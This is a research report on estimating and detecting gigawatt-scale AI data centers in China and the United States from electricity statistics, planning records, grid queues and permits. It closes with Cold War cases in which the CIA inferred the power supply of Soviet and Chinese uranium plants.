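Z.ai's finances support the same conclusion. It raised several billion dollars from its Hong Kong stock listing and a later share sale, according to SBS. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $30 billion, including chips. Edison reports that SemiAnalysis puts Galaxy's construction cost below $3 million per megawatt, or $3 billion per gigawatt. At that price, Z.ai could have afforded the buildings, but not the chips unless it rented them or somebody else paid.

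If Bloomberg's source is right, China has a gigawatt-sized set of buildings that no outsider has publicly identified. Epoch AI either hasn't listed the site or has listed it with a much lower capacity.

### Announced and operating capacity

The table compares these projects with two campuses that Epoch AI has measured from satellite images, and with Ulanqab as a whole.

| Project | Announced or projected | In operation | Basis for the operating figure |
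|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | 1 GW | None yet | Bloomberg's sources |
| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | Over 2 GW, including 800 MW of IT power by the end of 2027 | 120 MW in September 2026, about 200 MW in late October | Site visit, satellite study |
| Z.ai, location unknown | 1 GW | Perhaps 20 MW | Disputed chip count |
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | 700 MW of IT power by late 2027 | 221 MW of IT power | Satellite images |
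| Huawei Horinger | 351 MW of IT power by early 2028 | 170 MW of IT power | Satellite images |
| All data centers in Ulanqab | More than 25 GW of IT power in signed agreements | 0.92 GW average draw in early 2026 | Electricity statistics |

Epoch AI's projections for VNET and Huawei are based partly on buildings already visible from above. Ulanqab as a whole has a much larger gap between plans and operation, since its data centers drew less than 4% of the power in the signed agreements. Rystad expects all of China's data centers to grow from 32 GW to a little over 60 GW by 2030. The research firm BNEF expects computing capacity in active use to more than double in five years, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). Ulanqab's agreements alone would account for most of the growth Rystad expects, so companies will probably build many of these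 projects late or not at all.

The companies in the headlines may not have the most capacity in operation. Alibaba's cloud business runs nearly half of Ulanqab's data centers, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). If Alibaba also accounts for nearly half of their power use, its sites there drew an average of 0.4 to 0.5 GW in early 2026, more than twice Galaxy's reported capacity in October.

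### Why announcements overstate

Local officials can count a project as soon as a company signs. By the end of 2025, Ulanqab had attracted 84 projects worth more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), Caixin Global reports. Inner Mongolia signed 12 more worth 186 billion yuan at a single conference, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* found that earlier announcements in the national computing hubs already totaled almost 75% of a planned 400 billion yuan, even though construction hadn't started on some of the projects.

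An investment total is also a poor guide to power capacity. Ulanqab's $74 billion would buy about 2.5 GW of data centers, including chips, at Epoch AI's $30 billion per gigawatt, but about 25 GW of buildings alone at Galaxy's construction cost. The total doesn't show whether the companies have promised chips as well as buildings.

Developers usually build in phases, and the later phases depend on customers. BTW Media reports that GDS, which rents out data centers, agreed to invest 30 billion yuan over five years in "GW-scale" clusters in Ulanqab, and that the average order for AI capacity is now a little over 50 MW. At that size, a company like GDS might need up to 20 orders to fill a gigawatt. VNET's campus is part of a 10 GW plan that runs to 2036. A finished phase may still stand empty for lack of chips, because China can't make them as fast as it builds data centers, according to Xataka.

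"Capacity" can mean the size of a grid connection, the total power planned for a site, the site's IT power or the power of the equipment now running. Some records give no power figure. World Construction Network describes a planned computing center in Ulanqab with 97,000 square meters of data rooms and 22,000 racks, the cabinets that hold servers. The racks would draw 132 MW at 6 kW each, as in an ordinary data center, or 1.1 GW at 50 kW each, which is common for AI servers.

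However, an empty site isn't reason enough to dismiss an announcement. Caixin Global reports that a data center in China takes 6 to 12 months to build, and that a modular one in Ulanqab can be ready in 100 days.

### Chinese planning and corporate records

A large project also leaves administrative records, which are often more precise than a press release. These records vary by province, but the main types usually contain the following.

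| Record | When it appears | Usual contents |
|---|---|---|
| Investment filing | Before construction | Owner, location, planned size, total investment |
| Energy-conservation review | Before construction | Expected yearly energy use, efficiency target |
| Environmental assessment | Before construction | Site plan and backup generators, or voltage and transformer capacity for a substation |
| Tender and award notices | Before and during construction | Quantities of chips, chillers or generators, prices, suppliers, delivery dates |
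| Acceptance notice | After construction | What the developer built, and how it differs from the plan |
| Listed company's report | Quarterly to yearly | Spending, large contracts, sometimes capacity in use |

The energy-conservation review is probably the most useful for finding a gigawatt campus, because it can include a direct figure for expected electricity use. China's 2023 rules exempted projects that use less than 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year and only a small amount of other energy. A gigawatt campus would use about 1,400 times that much electricity. But the figure in a review is a forecast for the finished project, and a developer might submit each phase as a separate project, so no single review would show a gigawatt.

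Acceptance notices are better evidence that something exists, but they come late. Tenders can show what equipment is going into a building, which satellite images can't. State-owned companies publish many of their tenders, but private developers can often buy chips without publishing anything. Z.ai's stock listing should eventually help, because a listed company could hardly leave a gigawatt site it owns out of its accounts.

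In July 2025, Bloomberg reported plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about 30 data centers in China's western deserts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. Bloomberg's journalists found the plans by combining investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. If each chip needs 1.4 kW with cooling, the average site, with fewer than 4,000 chips, would draw about 5 MW, and all the sites together about 160 MW. Since the records revealed sites this small, a gigawatt campus with the same paperwork should be easy to find. The records did not show whether the companies could get the chips, which US rules restricted.

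These records have become harder to access from abroad. In 2023 the academic database CNKI suspended some services for foreign subscribers, and the financial data company Wind stopped supplying some corporate information to overseas clients. Some local government websites don't open from foreign internet addresses. A revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, covers any documents or data related to national security, which makes it riskier to collect records in China for a foreign client. Failing to find a record from abroad is therefore weaker evidence that it doesn't exist than it was a few years ago, because it may still be available in China.

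### A survey of 207 AI data centers

The most systematic public search of Chinese sources is *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the US intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on US technology policy. Strider looked for sites that Chinese sources called an "intelligence computing center" or a "supercomputing center". It kept those that were owned by a Chinese organization, announced before March 2025, and linked by authoritative Chinese sources to machine learning or similar work.

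This produced a list of 207 sites, 106 of them in operation and 101 only announced. Every provincial-level region of mainland China except Tibet had at least one, and one site was in Indonesia and another in the Philippines. Strider recorded each site's address, dates, computing capacity, owners and suppliers where it could. The recorded capacities added up to more than 750,000 P, where P is the unit of computing that Qingyang's officials also use.

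The survey includes no power figures, but its total computing capacity allows a rough estimate. If one P takes as much power as an H100 with cooling, about 1.4 kW, all the sites together would need about 1 GW. Epoch AI's figures for VNET's campus imply a higher ratio, which would raise the total to almost 2 GW. Strider and SCSP found capacities for about 170 sites, so the average would be 6 to 11 MW per site. Their largest size class starts at 20,000 P, or roughly 30 to 50 MW, so it would group large data centers with gigawatt campuses.

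Even this total overstates what was running. Strider counted a site as operational if any part of it was, and it used the largest capacity anyone had announced for it. It expected many sites to take five to ten years to reach that capacity. Strider also couldn't always tell which numerical precision a source had used. The same chip can do about twice as many calculations per second at the precision common in AI as at the higher precision common in general computing, so some of the figures aren't comparable.

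The survey also missed sites. An analyst at an institute close to the Chinese government counted more than 250 AI computing centers finished or under construction by mid-2024, nine months before Strider's cutoff. If both used the same definition, Strider missed at least one in six. A search for two Chinese phrases would tend to miss sites whose owners call them cloud bases or big-data parks.

Such a list also goes out of date quickly. In July 2025, a month after the survey came out, Galaxy's site was still farmland and a small village, according to Lebanon24. Envision now plans a million P for that campus alone, more than Strider and SCSP found in all of China.

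### Sites that nobody wants to publicize

All three gigawatt projects became public because someone benefited from the publicity or needed something from outsiders. DeepSeek had to recruit engineers, Envision wanted customers, and Z.ai's investors gained from the news. Ulanqab's officials want to attract more companies. A campus that the Chinese state chose to keep secret would have no customers or shareholders to impress, and it could recruit through the military or a state-owned company without naming the site.

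A secret campus could also avoid much of the paperwork. Chinese companies normally submit investment filings through a national online platform, but projects that involve state secrets are exempt. The rules on publishing environmental assessments make a similar exception. The lack of a public filing is therefore only weak evidence that no such campus exists.

Some military-related computing is public. Strider and SCSP describe a computing center in Chengdu that advertises "smart military" services. They also found that 88 of the 856 organizations behind the 207 sites they surveyed, including parent companies, had ties to the military, the defense industry or organizations under US restrictions. The survey includes only announced sites, so it can't show how much military computing is secret.

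Building a gigawatt-scale campus in complete secrecy would still be difficult. A driver passing through Ulanqab's high-tech zone can see more than thirty data centers, according to The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape*. A remote military site would have far fewer passers-by, but it would need thousands of builders and many chips, either of which could lead to a leak. The US official who said DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia may also have had intelligence unavailable to journalists.

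The absence of reports should therefore lower an analyst's estimate much more for a commercial campus than for a secret one. Suppose, for illustration, that a commercial gigawatt campus has a 90% chance of appearing in public reports within a year of opening, and a secret state campus has a 30% chance. A year without reports would then reduce the odds that a commercial campus exists to a tenth of what they were, but reduce the odds of a secret one by only 30%.

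## The United States: large loads in small utility territories

In the United States, an analyst can often look up the electricity sales of the one utility that supplies a campus, and that utility may be small. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs chips for the AI developer Anthropic, can draw about a quarter of the highest load its utility has ever served. The same campus would be a little over 1% of the record load on the much larger Texas grid.

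### Who runs the grid and what they publish

Nearly 3,000 utilities deliver electricity in the United States. Most of the large ones have a monopoly in their territory, and a state commission approves their prices in public proceedings. Regional operators balance supply and demand over wider areas. PJM does this in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) does it for most of Texas. In the Southeast, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, generates power and sells it to more than 150 local utilities.

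The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, publishes hourly load for each of these systems. For example, *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record, exceeding 91 GW* (EIA, 2026) gives a record of 91.1 GW in Texas at 6 p.m. on July 22. EIA also publishes monthly electricity sales for each state and the larger utilities. Privately owned utilities report their monthly peak loads in a yearly filing to the federal energy regulator.

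These figures cover areas of very different sizes. PJM's highest loads are around 160 GW, so a gigawatt is well under 1% of them. But Indiana Michigan Power (I&M), the PJM member that serves New Carlisle, sold only 19.3 TWh to retail customers in 2025, according to its fact sheet (2026). That is less than a tenth of what Shanghai used.

### Where the load is growing

Texas has 14 of the sites in Epoch AI's database, more than any other state, followed by Ohio and Virginia with seven each. Virginia has the longest history of large data centers, which used about a quarter of the state's electricity in 2023. Dominion, the state's main utility, has been connecting roughly a gigawatt of data centers a year. A new gigawatt in Dominion's figures could therefore be an ordinary year's growth, spread over a dozen or more buildings with different owners.

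I&M's parent company, American Electric Power (AEP), operates in 11 states, including Ohio and Texas. About 2 GW of data centers joined its system in one quarter of 2025, according to Utility Dive's *Surging loads*, and AEP expects its peak load to rise from 37 GW to 65 GW by 2030. Customers have signed agreements for 36 GW of new load in AEP's Texas territory alone, up from 13 GW a few months earlier, according to Enerdata's *AEP (US) posts revenue growth (+11%) amid surging data center demand* (2026).

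That territory includes Abilene, where Oracle operates a campus for OpenAI. In September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had taken delivery of six of the eight buildings (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Epoch AI converts this to 618 MW of IT power, or 103 MW per building, and believes the last two opened around November 1. All eight buildings together come to 824 MW, the figure in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

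Memphis, where xAI has its two Colossus campuses, gets its power through a city-owned utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW). MLGW is the largest customer of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and accounts for about 9% of TVA's sales to local power companies, according to MLGW's *Annual Report 2025*. Data centers made up 18% of TVA's industrial load in 2025, according to Axios' *TVA pledges to tackle "electric rate fairness" as data center demand surges* (2026).

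### New Carlisle and Colossus 2 against their utilities

In November 2026, Epoch AI put New Carlisle at 1,037 MW of IT power and Colossus 2 at 946 MW, though it has since raised Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW. Multiplying the November figures by Epoch AI's default ratios of facility power to IT power, 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for xAI, gives facility power of about 1,244 MW for New Carlisle and 1,324 MW for Colossus 2. At a load factor of 80%, New Carlisle would use 8.7 TWh a year and Colossus 2 9.3 TWh.

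Epoch AI's estimate of 1,244 MW for New Carlisle is 26% of Indiana Michigan Power's record load of 4,837 MW, or 18 to 36% if the estimate is off by its usual factor of 1.4. The share is even larger in the company's Indiana territory, where it reports a 2024 peak of about 2,800 MW.

Colossus 2 is in TVA's much larger system. TVA's record winter peak was 32.6 GW in January 2009, according to The Electricity Forum's *Temperatures drop pushing power usage up*, and is now about 35 GW. The campus is less than 4% of that, but it equals almost nine years of growth in the record at the pace since 2009. MLGW's peak should be about 3 GW if its share of TVA's load is similar to its share of sales. Colossus 2 would then equal over 40% of MLGW's peak.

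The table divides the electricity a campus adds in a year by the typical unexplained variation in the area's growth, the same signal-to-noise test applied to the Chinese statistics. For the American areas it assumes variation of 3 percentage points, the same as for a Chinese province. The yearly totals for TVA, Memphis and Texas are rounded estimates. The Chinese rows assume a campus with one gigawatt of facility power, and the American rows assume that the grid supplies all of the campus's electricity.

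| Campus and area | Area's yearly use, TWh | Campus as share of peak load | Campus ÷ yearly growth in peak | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle in I&M | 19 | 26% | No new record since 2011 | 15 |
| Colossus 2 in TVA | 160 | 4% | 9 | 1.9 |
| Colossus 2 in Memphis | 13 | About 40% | – | 24 |
| Abilene in ERCOT | 500 | 1.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 GW in China | 10,368 | 0.06% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
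| 1 GW in Inner Mongolia | 500 | – | – | 0.5 |
| 1 GW in Ulanqab | 60 | – | – | 1.2 |
| 1 GW in Qingyang | 10 | – | – | 7 |

Three points may be too low for a utility as small as I&M, but New Carlisle's ratio is still 4.5 with the 10 points used for a Chinese prefecture. Texas and Inner Mongolia use about the same amount of electricity, so a gigawatt campus is equally hard to detect in both. It would be easier to detect in Qingyang than in Texas, provided someone publishes Qingyang's electricity consumption.

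### Whether published load data reveal them

New Carlisle should be easy to see in I&M's monthly sales. According to Industrial Info Resources, AEP's finance chief said in 2025 that Amazon and Google had both connected large data centers in Indiana. He expected AEP's retail sales growth to rise from 3% in 2024 to almost 9% in 2025, the company's largest acceleration since the late 1960s. An outsider could have noticed that jump without reading about AI, but it also includes customers in Ohio and Texas.

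I&M's record peak would have been a poor way to detect the New Carlisle campus. In August 2026, the utility's fact sheet still dated its highest load to July 21, 2011, although Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) had projected that the campus would pass a gigawatt of facility power that January. The fact sheet may not have included summer 2026. But I&M's other load was so far below the old record that a campus could have added several hundred megawatts without breaking it. An analyst needs the year-to-year change in load, preferably on days with similar weather.

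AEP also publishes how much new load it expects each of its utilities to gain. In September 2025 it forecast that contracted customers would add 1,240 MW at I&M by 2026 and 3,192 MW by 2030, according to AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025). The 2026 figure nearly matches the estimate of New Carlisle's facility power, partly by coincidence, because the forecast also covers other customers. At a load factor of 80%, the campus would draw about 1,000 MW, leaving about 240 MW for the others.

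Most of Colossus 2's power may never appear in TVA's load. In August 2025, MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, said that his utility would supply only a small amount of power to xAI and that TVA might not supply much either (Hardiman, 2025, *TVA likely to be backup power for xAI*). A 150 MW draw from the grid would be 0.4% of TVA's peak and impossible to detect in its total load. The ratios for Colossus 2 in the table are therefore upper limits.

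Utility bills recorded the older Colossus campus's electricity use, but reporters had to obtain copies. The Daily Memphian's *From partial records to massive bills* (2026) reports that xAI spent an average of $4.5 million a month on electricity in 2025, and that its use rose in April, when it appeared to connect fully to a new substation. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a plausible industrial price, that spending implies an average load of about 100 MW. The newspaper's earlier article, *Where will xAI rank among Memphis water users?* (2024), used records obtained under the state's public records law to report that xAI could become one of MLGW's five largest customers.

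### Rate cases, contracts and tax agreements

A utility that wants its customers to pay for new power plants has to persuade the state commission, and opponents can question the need for them. In September 2025, I&M asked Indiana for permission to acquire up to 3,300 MW of on-demand power, probably from gas, and 800 MW of clean energy. WFYI (2025) reports that the total was about twice what I&M already had, and that I&M said openly it was for data centers. Consumer advocates put the cost at more than $5 billion and objected that nobody knew how much of it the technology companies would pay.

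Data-center companies take part in such cases. Amazon's data-center subsidiary joined the proceedings three weeks after I&M filed, and Google participated through a group of industrial customers. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026) names both. In a related case, the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026) reports that I&M first supplied power to Google's Fort Wayne site in November 2024. Analysts can read all of this from abroad.

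The most useful numbers are usually missing. Indiana's consumer counselor, who represents the public in these cases, wanted I&M to provide the actual load profile and yearly demand of each new large customer. Under the settlement, I&M will report its large customers' demand and energy in a later rate case, but only as a combined total, and it can still ask to keep parts confidential. That total would be informative if there were two or three such customers, but with ten it would be only about as useful as Ulanqab's combined figure for all its data centers.

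Large-load tariffs, the special terms utilities set for very big customers, help separate serious projects from speculation. Indiana Michigan Power's terms include long commitments, exit fees, minimum bills and collateral (*Reliable Affordable Power*, 2026). In central Ohio, requests to AEP fell from 38 GW to 13 GW after it told developers to pay a non-refundable study fee or leave the queue. AEP then counted 85% of that, the minimum share the tariff makes customers pay for, which left 11.1 GW.

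Local tax agreements reveal some of a project's size because officials have to defend them. Kern reports that Oracle's representatives have said Abilene will collect about $30 million a year despite a tax abatement and that the campus will bring 1,000 long-term jobs. The Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run it at about 100. Such figures, much like a Chinese city's investment totals, confirm that a project exists, but they come from people who want it to look valuable.

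### The gas turbines in Memphis

xAI built its campuses faster than the local grid could supply them, and the gas turbines it used instead made them more conspicuous. The aerial photographs of 35 turbines at the first campus date from spring 2025, when xAI had applied for a permit for 15 but didn't have one yet. The county health department granted it that July. The photographs came from opponents of the turbines, chiefly the Southern Environmental Law Center, which objected to the air pollution. A campus with an ordinary grid connection would have given them much less to photograph, and no missing permits to complain about.

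For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's notes in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Analysts therefore had to check two states' records, but the move didn't hide much. Epoch AI saw that the turbines looked connected and that construction around them had nearly stopped. It concluded from this and from posts by Elon Musk, xAI's founder, that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running.

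Gas turbines that powered the whole campus would be easy to notice. Supplying 1,324 MW would take about 44 turbines of 30 MW each. They would need a gas supply, exhaust stacks and air permits, and neighbors would hear them. But TVA's hourly load would not include the electricity they produced, so an analyst who used only load data would conclude that Memphis had no gigawatt campus.

This kind of visibility depends on the shortage of grid power. A developer that can draw a gigawatt from the grid nearby has little reason to install dozens of turbines, except as backup. Most developers in China are in that position, or at least closer to it than xAI was in Memphis.

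### Texas's queue of 474 gigawatts

An interconnection queue is the list of projects that have asked a utility or grid operator for a connection. In June 2026 ERCOT was tracking requests for about 474 GW from large customers, about 90% of it for data centers (Vegas, *ERCOT Update*, 2026). That is over five times Texas's record load. *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* (lli-radar, 2026), an independent tally of ERCOT's slides, puts the queue at 38 GW four years earlier.

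Only about 1% of the queue is operating so far. ERCOT had seen 5.9 GW of large load operating in April, and another 3.2 GW had approval to switch on but wasn't operating, according to its monthly report (ERCOT, 2026). lli-radar counts only 3.9 GW in operation in March. The lower figure may be the most the sites drew at the same moment, and the higher one the sum of each site's own maximum.

The queue is so inflated because joining it was almost free. A company only had to fill out an information form, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close* (2026). Speculators could reserve a place before they had land, money or a customer. Serious developers also inflated the queue by applying at several sites and planning to build at the best one, according to BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests* (2026). If one of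 these developers filed five 1 GW applications, an analyst who counted each as a campus would overcount by at least four.

Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that the queue held 80 projects of more than a gigawatt each when it was less than half its present size. Abilene is the only Texas campus that Epoch AI puts close to a gigawatt today. ERCOT's preliminary forecast carried over the queue's overstatement of demand. It put peak load in 2032 at 368 GW, four times the current record, which ERCOT itself says is wrong.

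Texas has been trying to filter the list. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires large customers to pay a $100,000 fee, prove that they control a site, and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. ERCOT also decided to study the more advanced projects together in a first group called Batch Zero. By late July it had reviewed 688 projects and found that 315 had no qualifying study. About 205 GW was eligible, still more than twice the state's record load. In August, Governor Greg Abbott paused the process until ERCOT had audited the projects, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026).

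Little of the information collected in the audit is public. ERCOT asked over 250 questions about more than 400 projects, and 95% of the projects responded. But it promised to keep individual answers confidential unless the developer agreed to release them. By December 3, only six projects had indicated that they would, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT then offered to publish each site's county instead of its coordinates, because developers didn't want to reveal exact locations. The state won't list the projects that refuse to disclose.

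A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a response. Texas has sent data centers a yearly survey of their water use since 2020, and failing to return it is a misdemeanor. In September 2026 the state's attorney general opened an investigation into hundreds of developments that hadn't responded, according to Mondaq's *Texas Escalates Data Center Oversight With Attorney General Water-Use Investigation*. The survey doesn't cover sites still in planning, so even a full response would give no early warning of them.

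A campus with its own power plant and no grid connection can avoid the queue. Such sites generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, though they may still have to register with the state's utility commission, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). The oil company Chevron is building one such plant for Microsoft. A gas plant of this kind still needs an air permit, and the permit alone can reveal the project. The first data-center permit after Texas ended its freeze in November appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, Kern reports.

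So the queue is poor evidence that a particular campus exists, and a campus may exist without appearing in it. A queue entry is more useful alongside evidence of spending, such as a signed supply contract, a substation or cleared land. The political fight over data centers may make developers even more reluctant to disclose their plans. Gina Hinojosa, who won the 2026 election for governor, has promised a moratorium on new data centers.

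### Why American campuses are easier to see

Analysts in the United States benefit from small grid territories, slow demand growth, disclosure laws and scarce power. Small territories probably matter most for load data. The whole country uses about 4,200 TWh a year, so with the 1.3 points of noise assumed for China's national total, a gigawatt campus would have a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.13. That is higher than China's 0.05 but still far too low to detect the campus. The ratio reaches 15 at New Carlisle because I&M publishes its own sales, which are less than 1% of the national total.

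When load grows slowly, a sudden jump has fewer possible explanations. A gigawatt was remarkable at I&M partly because the utility's peak record had stood for 15 years. But this advantage is already disappearing. I&M expects its Indiana peak to pass 7,000 MW around 2030, and PJM's *2025 Indiana State Infrastructure Report* (2026) forecasts that the state's summer peak will grow by 3.5% a year for a decade. The next gigawatt campus in northern Indiana will be one of several, and an analyst who looks only at load may not be able to tell them apart.

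Disclosure laws make it possible to link a gigawatt of unexplained demand to a named campus. I&M's sales could show that a large new customer had arrived, but the commission's files show that Amazon and Google were among the customers. Scarce power also leads to more filings, because a utility with plenty of spare capacity wouldn't need to ask for 3,300 MW or argue about who should pay for it.

If an American site were classified, public disclosure would be the first means of detecting it to fail. The government could keep the operator's name out of the utility's public filings, and public records laws exempt classified information. The president can also exempt a federal facility from air-pollution rules when national interests require it. Consumer advocates might still ask why an unnamed customer needed a new power plant, but they might have to sign a confidentiality agreement before getting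 an answer.

A secret campus would still be hard to hide in a small utility territory. A classified campus at New Carlisle would raise I&M's reported sales by 45%, whatever the utility called the customer, unless I&M falsified its figures or the site generated its own power. The government could avoid this by building where demand is already growing quickly. In Dominion's territory, a secret gigawatt would look like another year's growth in commercial data centers, and in Texas it would equal half a year's growth in peak load. Power is scarce in both places, so the site would need its own turbines or would have to take capacity that other customers had been waiting for.

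In principle, small territories also make campuses easier to detect in China. Qingyang uses about half as much electricity as I&M, so a campus there should be about as obvious as New Carlisle if electricity use in both places varied by the same percentage. But Qingyang's yearly bulletin leaves out total consumption, whereas federal rules require I&M to report its sales.

Electricity demand in China grows slowly only in particular places and periods. National consumption rose by 1.6% in the third quarter of 2026, close to an American rate, but the data-center clusters where an analyst would search are growing by 40% a year or more. Chinese energy-conservation reviews and environmental notices partly substitute for American permits, but officials can withhold them, and no consumer advocate cross-examines the grid company about its largest customers.

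Signs of scarce power are least useful for detecting AI campuses in China. A developer there may need a new substation in a region where supply is tight on summer evenings, but it seldom has to build its own gas plant beside a city. An analyst whose experience comes from Memphis would look for turbines, permit disputes and a public argument over electricity bills, but a gigawatt campus in Inner Mongolia could open without any of them.

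## Earlier attempts to find hidden plants by their power use

In the 1950s and 1960s, the CIA tried to measure secret Soviet and Chinese uranium plants by their electricity use. Later evidence shows that it estimated one Soviet plant's power to within about 10%. It also understood a Chinese plant's power supply fairly well, but was wrong by at least two years about when that plant would make bomb material. In 2021, the Chinese government searched its own grid for banned cryptocurrency mines. Grid companies found thousands of mining computers, but a fifth of the world's Bitcoin mining was still in China months after the ban.

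### The Urals, 1958–59

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and bombs typically need about 90%. Early enrichment plants raised the share by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers, a process called gaseous diffusion. Each barrier raises the share only slightly, so a plant needs thousands of stages, each with a compressor. The compressors use so much electricity that an analyst who knows a plant's power use can estimate how much uranium it enriches.

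The Soviet Union built its main nuclear sites in closed cities that didn't appear on maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*. It also classified information about the Urals power system, which supplied several of them. Henry Lowenhaupt of the CIA had wanted aerial photographs of such plants since the 1940s, partly to judge how much electricity and cooling water they used. He recalls in the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* that in December 1949 the State Department rejected his plan to fly a bomber over the Urals and ditch it in the Barents Sea.

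The best clue was a photograph in the July 1958 issue of *Ogonëk*, a Soviet picture magazine. Lowenhaupt, in *The Decryption of a Picture*, writes that his colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's power supply, found it. It showed the control room of the Urals grid in Sverdlovsk, with a wall diagram of power stations, lines and substations. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and somebody had cropped the edges. Reeves didn't know what the symbols meant or how much of the region the diagram covered.

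Reeves first identified the Kama hydroelectric station, because one part of the wall diagram matched a diagram of the station's line connections in a Soviet trade journal. Other publications described two 220 kV lines from Kama to a substation near Sverdlovsk, and a line that reached the same substation from the east. He followed these lines on the wall diagram to identify the stations at their other ends. British engineers had visited two power stations in 1957 and reported five and eight generators. The parts of the wall diagram that Reeves had matched to those stations had five and eight dots, so he could count the generators at other stations by counting dots.

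Reeves also noticed large substations that no city needed, in about the right positions for three nuclear sites. The most important was at Verkh Neyvinsk, where the CIA already knew of a diffusion plant. The Soviet press had reported two 220 kV lines from a power station at Nizhnyaya Tura, in the north, to Sverdlovsk, but the photograph showed only one reaching the city. A book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals gave the first line's length as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh Neyvinsk instead of Sverdlovsk. A reconnaissance balloon photograph then showed that the route bypassed the industrial city in between. He concluded that the Nizhnyaya Tura power station existed to supply nuclear sites.

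Seven 110 kV lines and three 220 kV lines supplied Verkh Neyvinsk. At roughly 100 MW for each 110 kV line and 200 MW for each 220 kV line, they could have carried at most about 1,300 MW. To estimate the actual flow, Reeves used the theory of electrical networks. The power that generators put into a network must equal what users take out plus losses, and it divides among the lines in a predictable way. Reeves knew which stations fed the plant and how many generators each had, so he could work out how much power was left for it.

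In April 1959 Reeves estimated the power supply of the Verkh Neyvinsk plant at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. He also estimated 150 MW for the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym and up to 100 MW for an unidentified site near Nizhnyaya Tura. A U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites that July, but clouds hid Kyshtym. The CIA concluded from the pictures that his figure for Verkh Neyvinsk was about 10% too high, which would put the true supply at about 910 MW. This check was another estimate by the same agency, so it is weaker evidence than a meter reading. Still, Reeves had made his estimate before anyone had seen the plant from above.

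Reeves spent more than five months on the estimate. He remembered using 103 Soviet publications, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 from visiting delegations and about 25 local photographs. He also had some luck, such as finding a second copy of the picture that showed slightly more of the diagram. Meanwhile, CIA economists were trying to estimate the region's total generation and subtract ordinary consumption, as an analyst might do with a Chinese province's statistics. Lowenhaupt writes that managers doubted either method would give reliable figures, and the success he describes came mostly from tracing the power lines.

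Reeves measured the power use of a plant whose location he already knew, which is easier than finding one. U-2 pictures, rather than power use, revealed the purpose of the unidentified site, where the Soviet Union made and stored nuclear weapons. The Urals grid was also small enough for one person to reconstruct, while China's grid today is far too large for that.

### Lanzhou, 1963–64

China's first enrichment plant stood beside the Yellow River near Lanzhou, in the same province as Qingyang. Soviet experts helped build it until Moscow withdrew them in August 1960. American aerial photographs from 1959 showed a large building there with no power supply. In April 1962, the CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962) still described it as a suspected diffusion plant that was unfinished.

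By the following summer, analysts knew much more about the plant's electricity supply. The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) describes a substation at the plant and two transmission lines from a power station in the city, one of which looked complete. A nearby hydroelectric plant still needed a lot of work. Workers had begun to install transformers beside the main building, but the latest pictures, from June 1963, showed only 2 of a probable 38. The Federation of American Scientists' *Lanzhou Nuclear Fuel Complex* reports that US analysts thought the plant could get about 100 MW, based on its transformers and the spare output of the city's 200 to 250 MW power station. The size of the cooling towers was consistent with this estimate.

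But the CIA thought the building was too small to make bomb material. It had room for about 1,800 stages, and analysts believed that weapon-grade uranium required about 4,000. China would therefore need a second building, and construction on it might have recently begun. In July 1963 the CIA estimated that Lanzhou couldn't produce weapon-grade uranium before 1966, and probably not before 1968 or 1969.

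It did so less than six months later. Zhang (2017), in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, reconstructs the plant's history from Chinese publications. Workers had installed all the diffusion equipment by November 1962 and started the first part in April 1963. The plant produced 90% enriched uranium on January 14, 1964, and was in full operation that July.

By itself, the estimate of Lanzhou's power supply gave analysts no reason to rule out a Chinese uranium bomb in 1964. Enrichment is measured in separative work units (SWU). A physicist cited by Zhang estimated that Lanzhou could have made 136 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year at first, which takes up to 26,000 SWU. Later American diffusion plants used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Even if Lanzhou's older equipment had needed four times as much, the plant would have drawn only about 30 MW, less than a third of what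 analysts thought it could get.

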